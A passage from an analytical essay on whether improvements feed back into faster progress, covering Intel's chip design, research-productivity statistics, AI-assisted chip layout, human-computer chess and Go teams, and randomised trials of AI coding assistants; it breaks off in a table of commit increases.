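Yudkowsky proposed a test in a December 2008 blog post called *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998. He also asked how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they could use the speed without learning how the machines worked.

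Yudkowsky, who did not work at Intel, said he could not really answer but guessed that "not all that much happens" either way. If chips normally doubled every 18 months, he expected something like 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. He supposed that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers, so a lack of computing power was unlikely to be holding it back. If a design was too big for one old machine, Intel could link many together.

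The guess implies a very weak feedback loop. At one doubling every 18 months, computers become about 100 times as powerful in ten years. If that increase shortens the doubling time only from 18 months to 17, then 1% more computing power speeds up chip progress by about 0.012%.

Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and a former employee who signed himself Jed did. Jed had spent two years in process engineering, the part of the company that develops manufacturing methods. He wrote that more computing power did lead to faster progress, and that the relationship was probably close to linear. His main example was the search for critical paths. Engineers leave a safety margin wherever their simulations might be wrong, so better simulations let them cut the margins and run the chip faster. The simulations were usually limited by the available computing power. He also described a colleague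 who had worked out how to watch a running chip through an electron microscope, and whose software traced manufacturing faults that nobody else had been able to diagnose.

When Yudkowsky pressed him for a number, Jed considered design and manufacturing separately. He thought chip design would speed up almost in proportion to computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. Design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, which suggested to him that the added complexity had absorbed the extra computing power. He conservatively assumed that faster computers would not speed up process development, the work of making transistors smaller, because it takes a lot of physical experimenting. Since the manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, faster design would not directly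 produce more of them. Intel would instead have tried more radical designs with the same number of transistors.

On this account the two men were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky asked about the doubling of transistors, which depends mostly on manufacturing, while Jed's strongest evidence was about design. Jed's account also makes the two halves of the thought experiment asymmetric, because design and process development overlap and the slower of them sets the pace. Computers from the future would speed up design, but the engineers would then have to wait for the factory. Computers from the past would slow design until it held up the factory, unless the engineers settled for simpler chips. Jed expected them to do that, by leaving wider safety margins and moving sooner to chips made of several copies of one modest processor.

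Yudkowsky admitted that he "had no idea" Intel relied so heavily on physical simulation, but he saw a way to test the claim. Jed had said that Intel needed fast individual processors because it is hard to write software that spreads a simulation over many of them. The speed of individual processors had stopped rising quickly around 2004, so Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law would now slow down too. Jed thought not, because programmers had become good enough at dividing up the work to keep pace for another ten years or so. Another commenter found it suspicious that parallel software should improve at exactly the rate needed to keep Moore's law on schedule. Transistor counts kept doubling for at least another decade, which suggests that single-processor speed had never been the main constraint on them.

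Yudkowsky imagined engineers who, like Solomonoff's artificial researchers, run on the chips they design. If they got chips from six doublings ahead, they would think 64 times as fast, as measured by an outside clock. Intel's real engineers thought at the same speed whatever computers they used.

### Intel as a superhuman system

The software engineer Ramez Naam drew a different lesson from Intel in a 2010 essay, which Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam regarded Intel as an existing self-improving superintelligence. Its giant teams of people and computers designed chips that no unaided person could design. The new chips ran better simulations and design software, which took over more of the work from the hundreds of people on the next project. Yet Intel had not far outpaced the rest of the world. Its percentage growth was slowing, as was Google's, and Naam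 concluded that any positive feedback in a large system eventually meets negative feedback.

Vinding adds that Intel depends on the rest of the world economy, as Engelbart's laboratory did. He argues that if a million times as many agents started writing software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit them.

Slowing sales growth is weak evidence here, because sales can level off when the market is full even if the engineers are improving as fast as ever. Intel's later manufacturing delays are stronger evidence. Its next major manufacturing process, the 10-nanometre process, was due around 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. By then TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, had overtaken it. Intel had enough computers but struggled to print and etch the smaller features reliably, which Jed had said better computers would not speed up much.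 The loop inside the company also did not protect it from rivals, who could buy similar computers and much the same design software.

### Counting the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the chip industry's progress with its research effort. It measures progress by the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which held steady at about 35% a year (compounding continuously) from 1971 to 2014. It measures effort by adding up the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and dividing the total by the pay of highly skilled workers. The resulting "effective number of researchers" counts money spent on equipment as if it had hired people.

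The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at the same percentage rate. By this measure, each researcher became an eighteenth as productive, a fall of about 7% a year. Growth held steady only because the industry kept adding researchers. Other fields showed the same pattern. American crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% or so a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

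These figures give a rough estimate of the reproduction number, which is the help that each gain gives to the next, divided by the rise in difficulty. Productivity fell by 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, so every 1% increase in transistors left researchers about 0.2% less productive, even after any help from better computers. If 1% more computing power sped up their work by 0.012%, as Yudkowsky's guess implies, difficulty rose by 0.212% and the reproduction number was about 0.06. If it sped up their work by a full 1%, as Jed's "close to linear" would imply if it applied to transistor counts, difficulty rose by 1.2% and the number was about 0.83. The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, but both are below 1 because productivity fell.

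In Ord's growth equation, r is about 0.8. If the industry had kept its research staff at its 1971 size for the whole period, and if difficulty rises with the number of transistors, then by the same arithmetic chips would have improved about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of more than a millionfold. They would have had roughly as many transistors as Intel's processors of around 1990, and would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two.

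### Objections to the count

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the answer depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as something that raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same growth curve implies that research productivity rose. Chips gained about 1.16 million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher was about 64,000 times as productive.

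The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, made a related complaint about an early draft, which gave the increase in researchers as 25-fold. He thought it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By his count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and he was not surprised that the next doubling would take 25 times as much work as the first.

Both objections to the phrase "harder to find" are fair, but they matter less here, because a compounding process has to keep improving by equal percentages without needing more and more outside effort, and chip making did not do that.

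Guzey and colleagues also question the 18. They reach a different answer in four steps:

1. Leaving out research that has nothing to do with semiconductors reduces 18 to 8. Bloom and colleagues made this adjustment themselves as an alternative estimate.
2. If half the remaining research went into things like solar cells and sensors, 8 becomes 4.
3. If the most gifted people moved to software, and the average researcher therefore had a quarter as many ideas, 4 becomes 1.
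4. If ageing, bureaucratic firms made it twice as hard to get an idea into production, 1 becomes a half.

If that last figure were right, ideas would be getting easier to find, and the reproduction number would be slightly above 1. But only the first step comes from industry data. The others are assumptions chosen to show how sensitive the result is, and Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. If it rose by a factor of 8, productivity would still have fallen by nearly 5% a year.

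Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, however, describes work by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that across the economy, American firms get at least as many patents per research dollar as in 1977, and about three times as many "breakthrough" patents, meaning ones that later patents resemble. They blame slow growth on markets that no longer reward the best firms. That could explain why a good seed variety fails to raise crop yields, since farmers may never plant it. But it explains chips poorly, because the transistor count comes from products that companies made and sold. The article calls Moore's law perhaps the most compelling evidence that Bloom and colleagues have.

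Transistor counts may overstate the industry's progress. The blog Nintil points out that Bloom and colleagues took the optimistic view that progress was continuing as usual and asked only what it cost. Had they measured the speed of a single processor, they would have found progress slowing after 2004 while research spending kept rising. *Below the Surface* (2026), a study of the pressures on science, adds that physical limits and rising costs both affect Moore's law and are hard to separate. Better design tools might push back a limit set by cost, but they can only help engineers get closer to a physical one.

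### Where the extra researchers came from

The industry could afford all these researchers because of a second feedback loop. Better chips increased sales, which paid for more engineers, much as better technology let Kremer's farmers support more people.

If chip sales paid for the whole 18-fold increase, then the industry and its customers together had a reproduction number of about 1, because each generation of chips brought in just enough money to produce the next at the same pace. The steady pace may have been planned. Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that Intel might have adjusted its research budget to keep up with what the industry expected from Moore's law, which would have hidden an uneven rise in the underlying difficulty. He also noted that Intel's computers improved much faster than its research budget grew.

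The loop through money has a limit that simulation and layout software do not, because chip companies cannot take an ever larger share of the world's spending. The loop would also weaken if customers stopped paying more for better chips, although spending on AI has recently strengthened it considerably.

### Firms that improve one another

Tim Tyler, the commenter whose views had prompted Yudkowsky's thought experiment, argued in a reply to the post that the loop extended beyond Intel, whose processors he called "just one organ in the self-improving ecosystem". He accepted that Intel's chips had only small direct effects on the company's own productivity, but said they also helped the people who wrote the software Intel used and the people who designed its monitors and keyboards.

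Burtsev has worked out what this would take. He gives each organisation a reproduction number for its internal loop, and each link between organisations a number for how much an improvement at one helps the next improvement at another. He puts these numbers in a table and calculates from it a single reproduction number for the network (the table's spectral radius). When the organisations are alike and share equally, the calculation is simple addition.

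Two imaginary chip firms each have an internal number of 0.6, so a 1% improvement at one leads to a further 0.6% there, then 0.36%, and fades. If each firm's improvements also help the other, with a strength of 0.5, the original 1% leads to 0.6% at the first firm and 0.5% at the second, or 1.1% in all. The next round brings 1.21%. The pair's combined number is 1.1, which is above 1, so improvements keep growing even though they would fade at either firm alone.

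Firms can form a self-reinforcing loop together even if none has one internally. Suppose a chip maker's improvements help a software company with a strength of 0.8, and the software company's improvements help the chip maker with a strength of 1.5. An improvement that makes the round trip comes back 1.2 times as large (0.8 × 1.5), so the network's growth factor per step is the square root of 1.2, or about 1.1. The chip industry works more like this. TSMC manufactures chips, Synopsys and Cadence sell design software, ASML makes the machines that print the patterns, and Nvidia designs chips that the others use for their calculations. A study of any one of these companies could miss a loop that runs through all of them.

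In one of Burtsev's illustrative simulations, three AI laboratories that share improvements freely, each below 1 on its own, complete the second stretch of progress in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that keep their improvements secret, the best of them exactly at 1, take 6.1 years, even though the sharing group has a fifth less research effort.

For chips, the figures from Bloom and colleagues largely settle the question for the years they cover. They added up research at dozens of firms, so their totals already include any help those firms gave one another, and research productivity still fell by 7% a year. Links between firms may well have raised the industry's number far above that of any single firm, but not above 1 unless we count the growing revenue from customers.

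### AI joins the design team

Since about 2020, companies have used AI on parts of chip design that older software did badly. The best-known and most disputed example concerns floorplanning, the stage of layout at which engineers decide where to put a chip's large blocks of memory. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described their method in *Nature* in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip. The program places one block at a time, other software fits the small gates in around the blocks, and the program receives a score based on the length and crowding of the wires. It trains on earlier chips, which should help it with new ones. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that human experts had spent months on. Google used it for its TPUs, the chips it uses to train its AI models.

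Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher who had challenged the results inside the company, lost his job in 2022 and sued. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego tested Google's published code and found that it generally did worse than a commercial program from Cadence. It also often did worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. The group also found that AlphaChip had benefited from rough initial positions supplied by another company's software. Igor Markov, who works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, published a harsher critique.

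Google's researchers answered in 2024 that Kahng's group had left out the practice stage, which was the point of the method. They also said the group had used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience, stopped the training too early and tested on outdated kinds of chip. *Nature* attached a note to Google's paper in 2023 saying that people had questioned its claims, then removed the note a year later when the researchers published an addendum. Google does not publish its TPU designs, and makers of commercial design software restrict the publication of comparisons, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests on TPUs. Repeated use in real products is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful to Google, but it does not show that AlphaChip beats the best commercial software.

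Even by Google's own figures, the gain was modest. In 2024 Google said that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of one TPU and 25 of a later one, Trillium, where the wires in those blocks were on average 6.2% shorter than in the human team's layouts. Shorter wires save power and time, but Trillium's peak speed was 4.7 times that of the earlier chip, so nearly all of the improvement came from other changes.

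Other uses save more labour. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that about ten people used to spend most of a year redrawing the company's library of standard gates whenever it moved to a new manufacturing process. By then, he said, an AI program called NVCell did 92% of the library in a few days on a couple of graphics chips, and people did the rest. This automates a complete task, but a small one. If a new processor takes a thousand engineers two years, an illustrative but plausible figure, NVCell saves about half of one per cent of the work.

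The next goal is to automate the steps between the tasks as well. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test programs, found a simplification in an arithmetic circuit that engineers then adopted for a future TPU. Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design the chips that train better AI. In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had turned a 219-word specification into a finished layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The layout follows manufacturing rules that universities wrote for research and that no factory uses.

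Manufacturing remains the slow part. Computers are speeding up some of it, such as calculating the shapes on the masks used to project a chip's pattern onto silicon. In 2023 Nvidia said that its graphics chips could do this for one mask in eight hours instead of two weeks. But a slice of silicon still takes roughly three months or longer to pass through a modern factory, and engineers need several rounds of making, testing and correcting before a new process works reliably. Even if AI cut the design time to nothing, engineers would still have to wait for the chips to be made.

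## Chess and Go played with machines

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world chess champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Computers had improved enormously in those twelve years, while human players had hardly improved. Because the rules stayed the same and every game produced a score, chess is a good test of what happens when only the computer in a human-computer team keeps improving.

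Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the gap between two players' ratings. A player 100 points ahead should score about 64%, and one 400 points ahead about 91%. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2,882, in 2014. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* puts the best chess programs, or engines, of about that time at 3,200 to 3,300, and cites the computer scientist Kenneth Regan's estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600. Some lists now rate Stockfish, a free engine, above 3,600. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another, so the comparison with people is rough, but no grandmaster could expect more than an occasional draw against a top engine.

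### Kasparov's experiment

In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria in León, Spain, in a match where each player used a computer running chess software. Kasparov called this "advanced chess". A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation, because neither player had to worry about tactical blunders.

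Six games are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a shared tool narrows the gap between its users. They don't show whether a grandmaster with a computer was better than a computer alone, because no computer played alone in León. That test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held the first of eight "freestyle" tournaments, open to any mixture of people and machines. Players came to call mixed teams centaurs.

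### Two amateurs and three computers

Two versions of Hydra, a machine built for chess, were among the favourites in the 2005 PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament. They had 16 and 32 processors, but neither reached the last eight. Six of the last eight teams were titled players using computers, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

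Four days later a team with no titled players won the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified them as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and 1398. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent should score about one point in every 300 games.

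Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or agreement among the engines. Each man explored different lines, and then they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz, whose tendencies they knew well. They had also prepared their openings thoroughly, and in the third game of the final they used one that Stephen had tested in hundreds of practice games. After sixteen moves they had more time on their clock than at the start, because each move added a few seconds. Later in that game nearly every engine recommended a pawn move, but they chose a queen move because it disrupted the only plan they thought their opponent had.

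Kasparov concluded from this that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone" and, more remarkably, he added, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The final alone is weak evidence, since the amateurs won one game and drew three. But they had already won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, each time a full point ahead of the rest of the field, so luck is unlikely to explain all of their success.

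The general lesson is less secure, because hardware prevailed in the next tournament. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports a victory for a team from the United Arab Emirates running Hydra. In June 2007 a 32-processor computer playing on its own came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished only sixth in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that the engine programmer Vasik Rajlich won the final with his wife Iweta, an international master.

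Regan checked the quality of the moves as well as the results. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a 2013 version of Stockfish to analyse 850 performances from the freestyle events and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, freestyle teams would have filled about half the top places. They took 42 of the top 50 when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half when ranked by how much their errors worsened their positions. The engines had more thinking time in some of the comparison matches, which strengthens the case for the freestyle teams. Human partners probably did help between 2005 and 2008, but not by the overwhelming margin the first tournament suggested.

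### The advantage disappears

In 2014, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel organised a 30-player tournament in which entrants chose each round whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) counted 96 games between the two kinds of player after 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, scoring 55.7%, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 rating points.

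Part of that lead came from playing white, and so moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. Weighting the two colours equally reduces the lead to about 30 points. If the two sides had been equally strong, the 37 decisive games would have split at least this unevenly about one time in ten. Against one privately built engine running on powerful hardware, the centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22.

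By Nickel's account, people still steered the game towards openings that suited them, decided when a position deserved more time, and chose between engines that disagreed. They also slowed play and made mistakes operating the software, while an engine playing alone kept calculating throughout its opponent's thinking time. Intagrand, a centaur team, won the event with 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). According to *playing chess with the devil* (2015), humans with computers clearly did beat computers alone, "at least until recently".

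In 2017 an engine called Zor won a large tournament against a mixed field, and the best centaur came third. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, posted by Ozymandias and Steamhammer on a computer chess forum, gives performance ratings that one participant calculated after 20 rounds. Zor was rated 2600 and the best centaurs 2589, 2588 and 2587. With so many draws, chance alone could shift a rating based on 20 games by about 25 points, and the participant had removed some results that he blamed on mouse slips. The ratings are therefore enough to show that the centaurs had lost their lead, but not that people had become a handicap.

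The participants mostly agreed with that reading. *$20,000 ICUC* is a discussion among Thomas A. Anderson, Cumnor, Ozymandias and others about how players had won their games. One participant still thought a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that the choice between them had become a matter of style. Another, Thomas Zipproth, wrote that most wins came from errors in a prepared opening or from games against weak opponents.

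Correspondence chess gives the human partner the best chance to contribute, because players have days to think about each move and may use engines throughout. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in 1968 with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two more, and in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) he says that one of his wins came from a clerical error. He writes that he used to win by preparing moves whose benefits lay too far ahead for engines to calculate. In a 2017 game against the Russian champion, he played a new move that at first glance seemed to lose a piece. In a game from his world final, he tried slow manoeuvring instead, and spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance one pawn. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so the game was drawn.

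Ten players shared the next title. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them drawn (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). According to Nickel (2025, *Not all draws are the same*), draws make up about 98% of games in many tournaments, and organisers are testing a scoring system that separates better draws from worse ones. These results are official and reliable, but hard to interpret. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect players will draw even if a human partner still improves one side's play.

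### Why the partner stopped helping

The advantage of a human-computer chess team, or centaur, over its stronger member rose and then fell. In 1985 a computer could add nothing to Kasparov's play. Around 2005 both the human and the computer had something to contribute, and by 2017 the human could add almost nothing. By Amdahl's law, a part that never improves should limit the whole, but chess players avoided this limit by leaving out the human. The centaur's advantage over a computer playing alone lasted about fifteen years.

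Better engines make a human partner less useful even if the person's judgement never gets worse. Suppose a player overrules the engine five times in a game, and a good correction gains as much as a bad one loses. If the engine is wrong in three of the five cases, the player comes out ahead. If a better engine is wrong in only one, the same player loses more than they gain and would do better to accept every recommendation.

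The player could still help by knowing when to intervene. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) studied this by pairing Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program that imitates human moves. A perfect chooser between the two could have played much better than either, so human-style moves still had some value. But a chooser with expert knowledge of chess achieved only a small part of this improvement, and a network that learned to choose by trial and error, without that expertise, did better.

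Choosing between engines had been one of the centaur's last jobs. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) points out that the choice matters again because engines differ, but that a program now makes it. For example, Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained versions of AlphaZero, the company's self-taught game program, to play in different styles. Picking the right version for each opening gained about 50 rating points, slightly more than the centaurs' lead in 2014.

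### Did the machines improve the people?

A computer can make people better at a task even after they can no longer help it do that task. Kasparov thought this was happening in chess, because a child anywhere could now practise against a top-level opponent at home. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and by 2010 players had broken it twenty more times. But young players also gained databases of millions of games and many more tournaments, so the records don't show how much engines helped.

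Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Top professionals beat every program until DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021.

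They evaluated human moves with KataGo, a free program far stronger than any person. For each position, it estimated the player's chance of winning after the player's move and after the move KataGo would have made. The smaller the difference, the better the human decision. They also looked for novel moves, those that took a game into a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records.

The quality of professional Go moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves became more common and, on average, better. This counts against the worry that players would simply become worse copies of the machine. A possible weakness is that KataGo, which rated the moves, learned in much the same way as the programs that players were studying, so it may favour their style. But it is so much stronger than people that moving closer to its ratings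 is still probably an improvement.

Sukwoong Choi, Hyo Kang and colleagues studied which players improved, using about 749,000 professional moves made around the time players could first run a strong Go program themselves. The improvement was largest early in the game. Younger players gained more, as did players in countries with more exposure to AI, which makes an unrelated change in professional Go a less likely explanation.

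Early moves are also the easiest for players to memorise, because opening positions recur and later ones almost never do. Henrik Karlsson writes, in an essay on the work by Minkyu Shin's team, that about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from the programs, and the other 60% from moves that differed from the program's choice. Not all of that 60% reflects understanding, because a player may have learned a program's second choice, or a pattern that happens to work in several positions.

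Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested understanding more directly in chess. They extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero and gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters solved new positions built on the same ideas, which they could not have memorised. All four did better than they had at the start. The study was small and some of the gain may have come from practice, but the results suggest that experts can learn ideas as well as moves from a machine.

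People can also learn where the machine is weak. Researchers trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it found that KataGo often failed to detect an opponent slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Humans no longer contributed anything in normal play, but they did again for a while when somebody looked for a different kind of mistake.

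### Why the gains do not compound

Better programs have made Go players stronger, but the players' improvement does not feed back into the programs. In Burtsev's terms, *a* is close to zero. It was larger when a grandmaster helped IBM tune Deep Blue and when the first AlphaGo was trained on millions of positions from strong players' games. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned entirely from its own games, so stronger professionals would not have improved it.

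AlphaZero's training includes a feedback loop. The program's games teach its network to choose better moves, and the improved network then plays games that are better training data. In chess, it overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, and five more hours added little. The loop improved the program's play but did not change its learning method or chips, which came from engineers whose work does not depend on how well anyone plays chess.

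Games also leave out much of what makes research difficult. The rules never change, a game shows within hours or seconds who played better, and a program can easily play millions of them. In Ashby's idea of amplifying intelligence, people set the standard for a good answer, but in chess the rules set it by defining checkmate. People may therefore remain useful for longer in fields where results take months or nobody has agreed on what counts as success. Perfect play also limits how far players can improve at any game, and chess engines may already be close to it. In research, a better chip or theory can open up problems that nobody could attempt before.

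## Programmers and other workers using AI assistants

More productive programmers can make better programming tools, which is partly why Engelbart chose to augment them first. Stronger chess players, by contrast, don't make stronger chess engines. If a self-reinforcing loop between people and computers exists anywhere in ordinary work, it should exist in programming. Programmers have had AI assistants since 2022, though at first these did little more than complete lines of code.

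### Slower, and sure of being faster

The best-known trial took place between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the research group METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

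Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined the jobs before the coin flip, using AI could not inflate the result through padded code or jobs split into several.

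The programmers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists who read the study's design predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts who read it predicted 38%.

Engelbart gave up controlled experiments because he thought a group would clearly notice its own progress. These programmers thought they were a fifth faster when they were a fifth slower, although they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Anyone who relies on toolmakers' own impressions could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

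Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that contributors pick up over the years. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more giving instructions, waiting and checking. None of these explanations is secure, because the study had only 16 participants.

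They do fit Yudkowsky's point about hidden mental labour. Someone who has known a program for five years often knows at once where a fix belongs, so an assistant can save them only a little typing. Becker and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI could reverse it even for experts.

### The programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents that could work through a task on their own were already in wide use. It covered 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten who returned, with a margin of error from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the newcomers, it estimates a 4% cut, with a margin from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

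METR regards these figures as unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

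Keeping jobs out of the trial can hide a large gain. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of a programmer's jobs and 50% on 20 others of the same length. The average saving is 14%, but the trial will measure only 5% if the programmer keeps those 20 out of it. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. AI probably did save these programmers time by late 2025, but the trial can't show how much.

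METR has since given all participants the same task, in the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). They had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, which means giving an existing model extra training. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

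A test for self-reinforcing growth needs this kind of measurement. The work could also feed back, since faster fine-tuning helps people who build AI. But the measurement covers a single task, chosen partly because success is easy to measure, and nobody worked without AI for comparison.

### Trials that found gains

Most earlier experiments had found that AI helped. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant, finished in 55.8% less time. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most programming and probably resembles a lot of the code that the AI learned from. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

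The largest body of randomised evidence comes from three field experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), programmers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that most of the gain went to junior programmers, while senior programmers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. With this breakdown, the experiments agree with METR's first trial more closely than the headline figures suggest.

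But experience does not always reduce the benefit. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which tracked 160,097 programmers, found that AI seemed to benefit the senior ones. It also estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, while programmers' total output had risen by only 3.6%. The share of code written by AI, which technology companies often announce, is therefore a poor measure of how much faster programmers are working.

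Newer tools may reward different skills. Early assistants mostly saved typing and looking things up, which helps beginners. Using an agent requires dividing a job into parts and judging the results, which experienced people do better. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of two such agents in early 2026 and found that both junior engineers and senior managers gained more than engineers in the middle.

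On average, engineers who adopted the agents completed 24% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study found that the boost from Cursor in open-source projects was gone by the third month. The Microsoft engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. But when Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false starting date three months earlier, the apparent gain disappeared, as it should. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

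The trials also differed in what they measured. METR timed tasks defined in advance, while the Microsoft study counted pull requests, which an engineer can increase by making each one smaller. METR studied experts working on familiar code, and the Microsoft study covered a mixed workforce. METR's 19% slowdown and the Microsoft study's 26% productivity gain therefore conflict less than they appear to.

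### How much of the extra code becomes software

Code can help produce the next tool only after someone finishes the software and other people start using it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI with similar programmers a year earlier. They measured the effect at several stages, from commits (saved batches of changes) to releases (versions ready for users).

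| Tools adopted | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and agents that work alongside the programmer | 140% |
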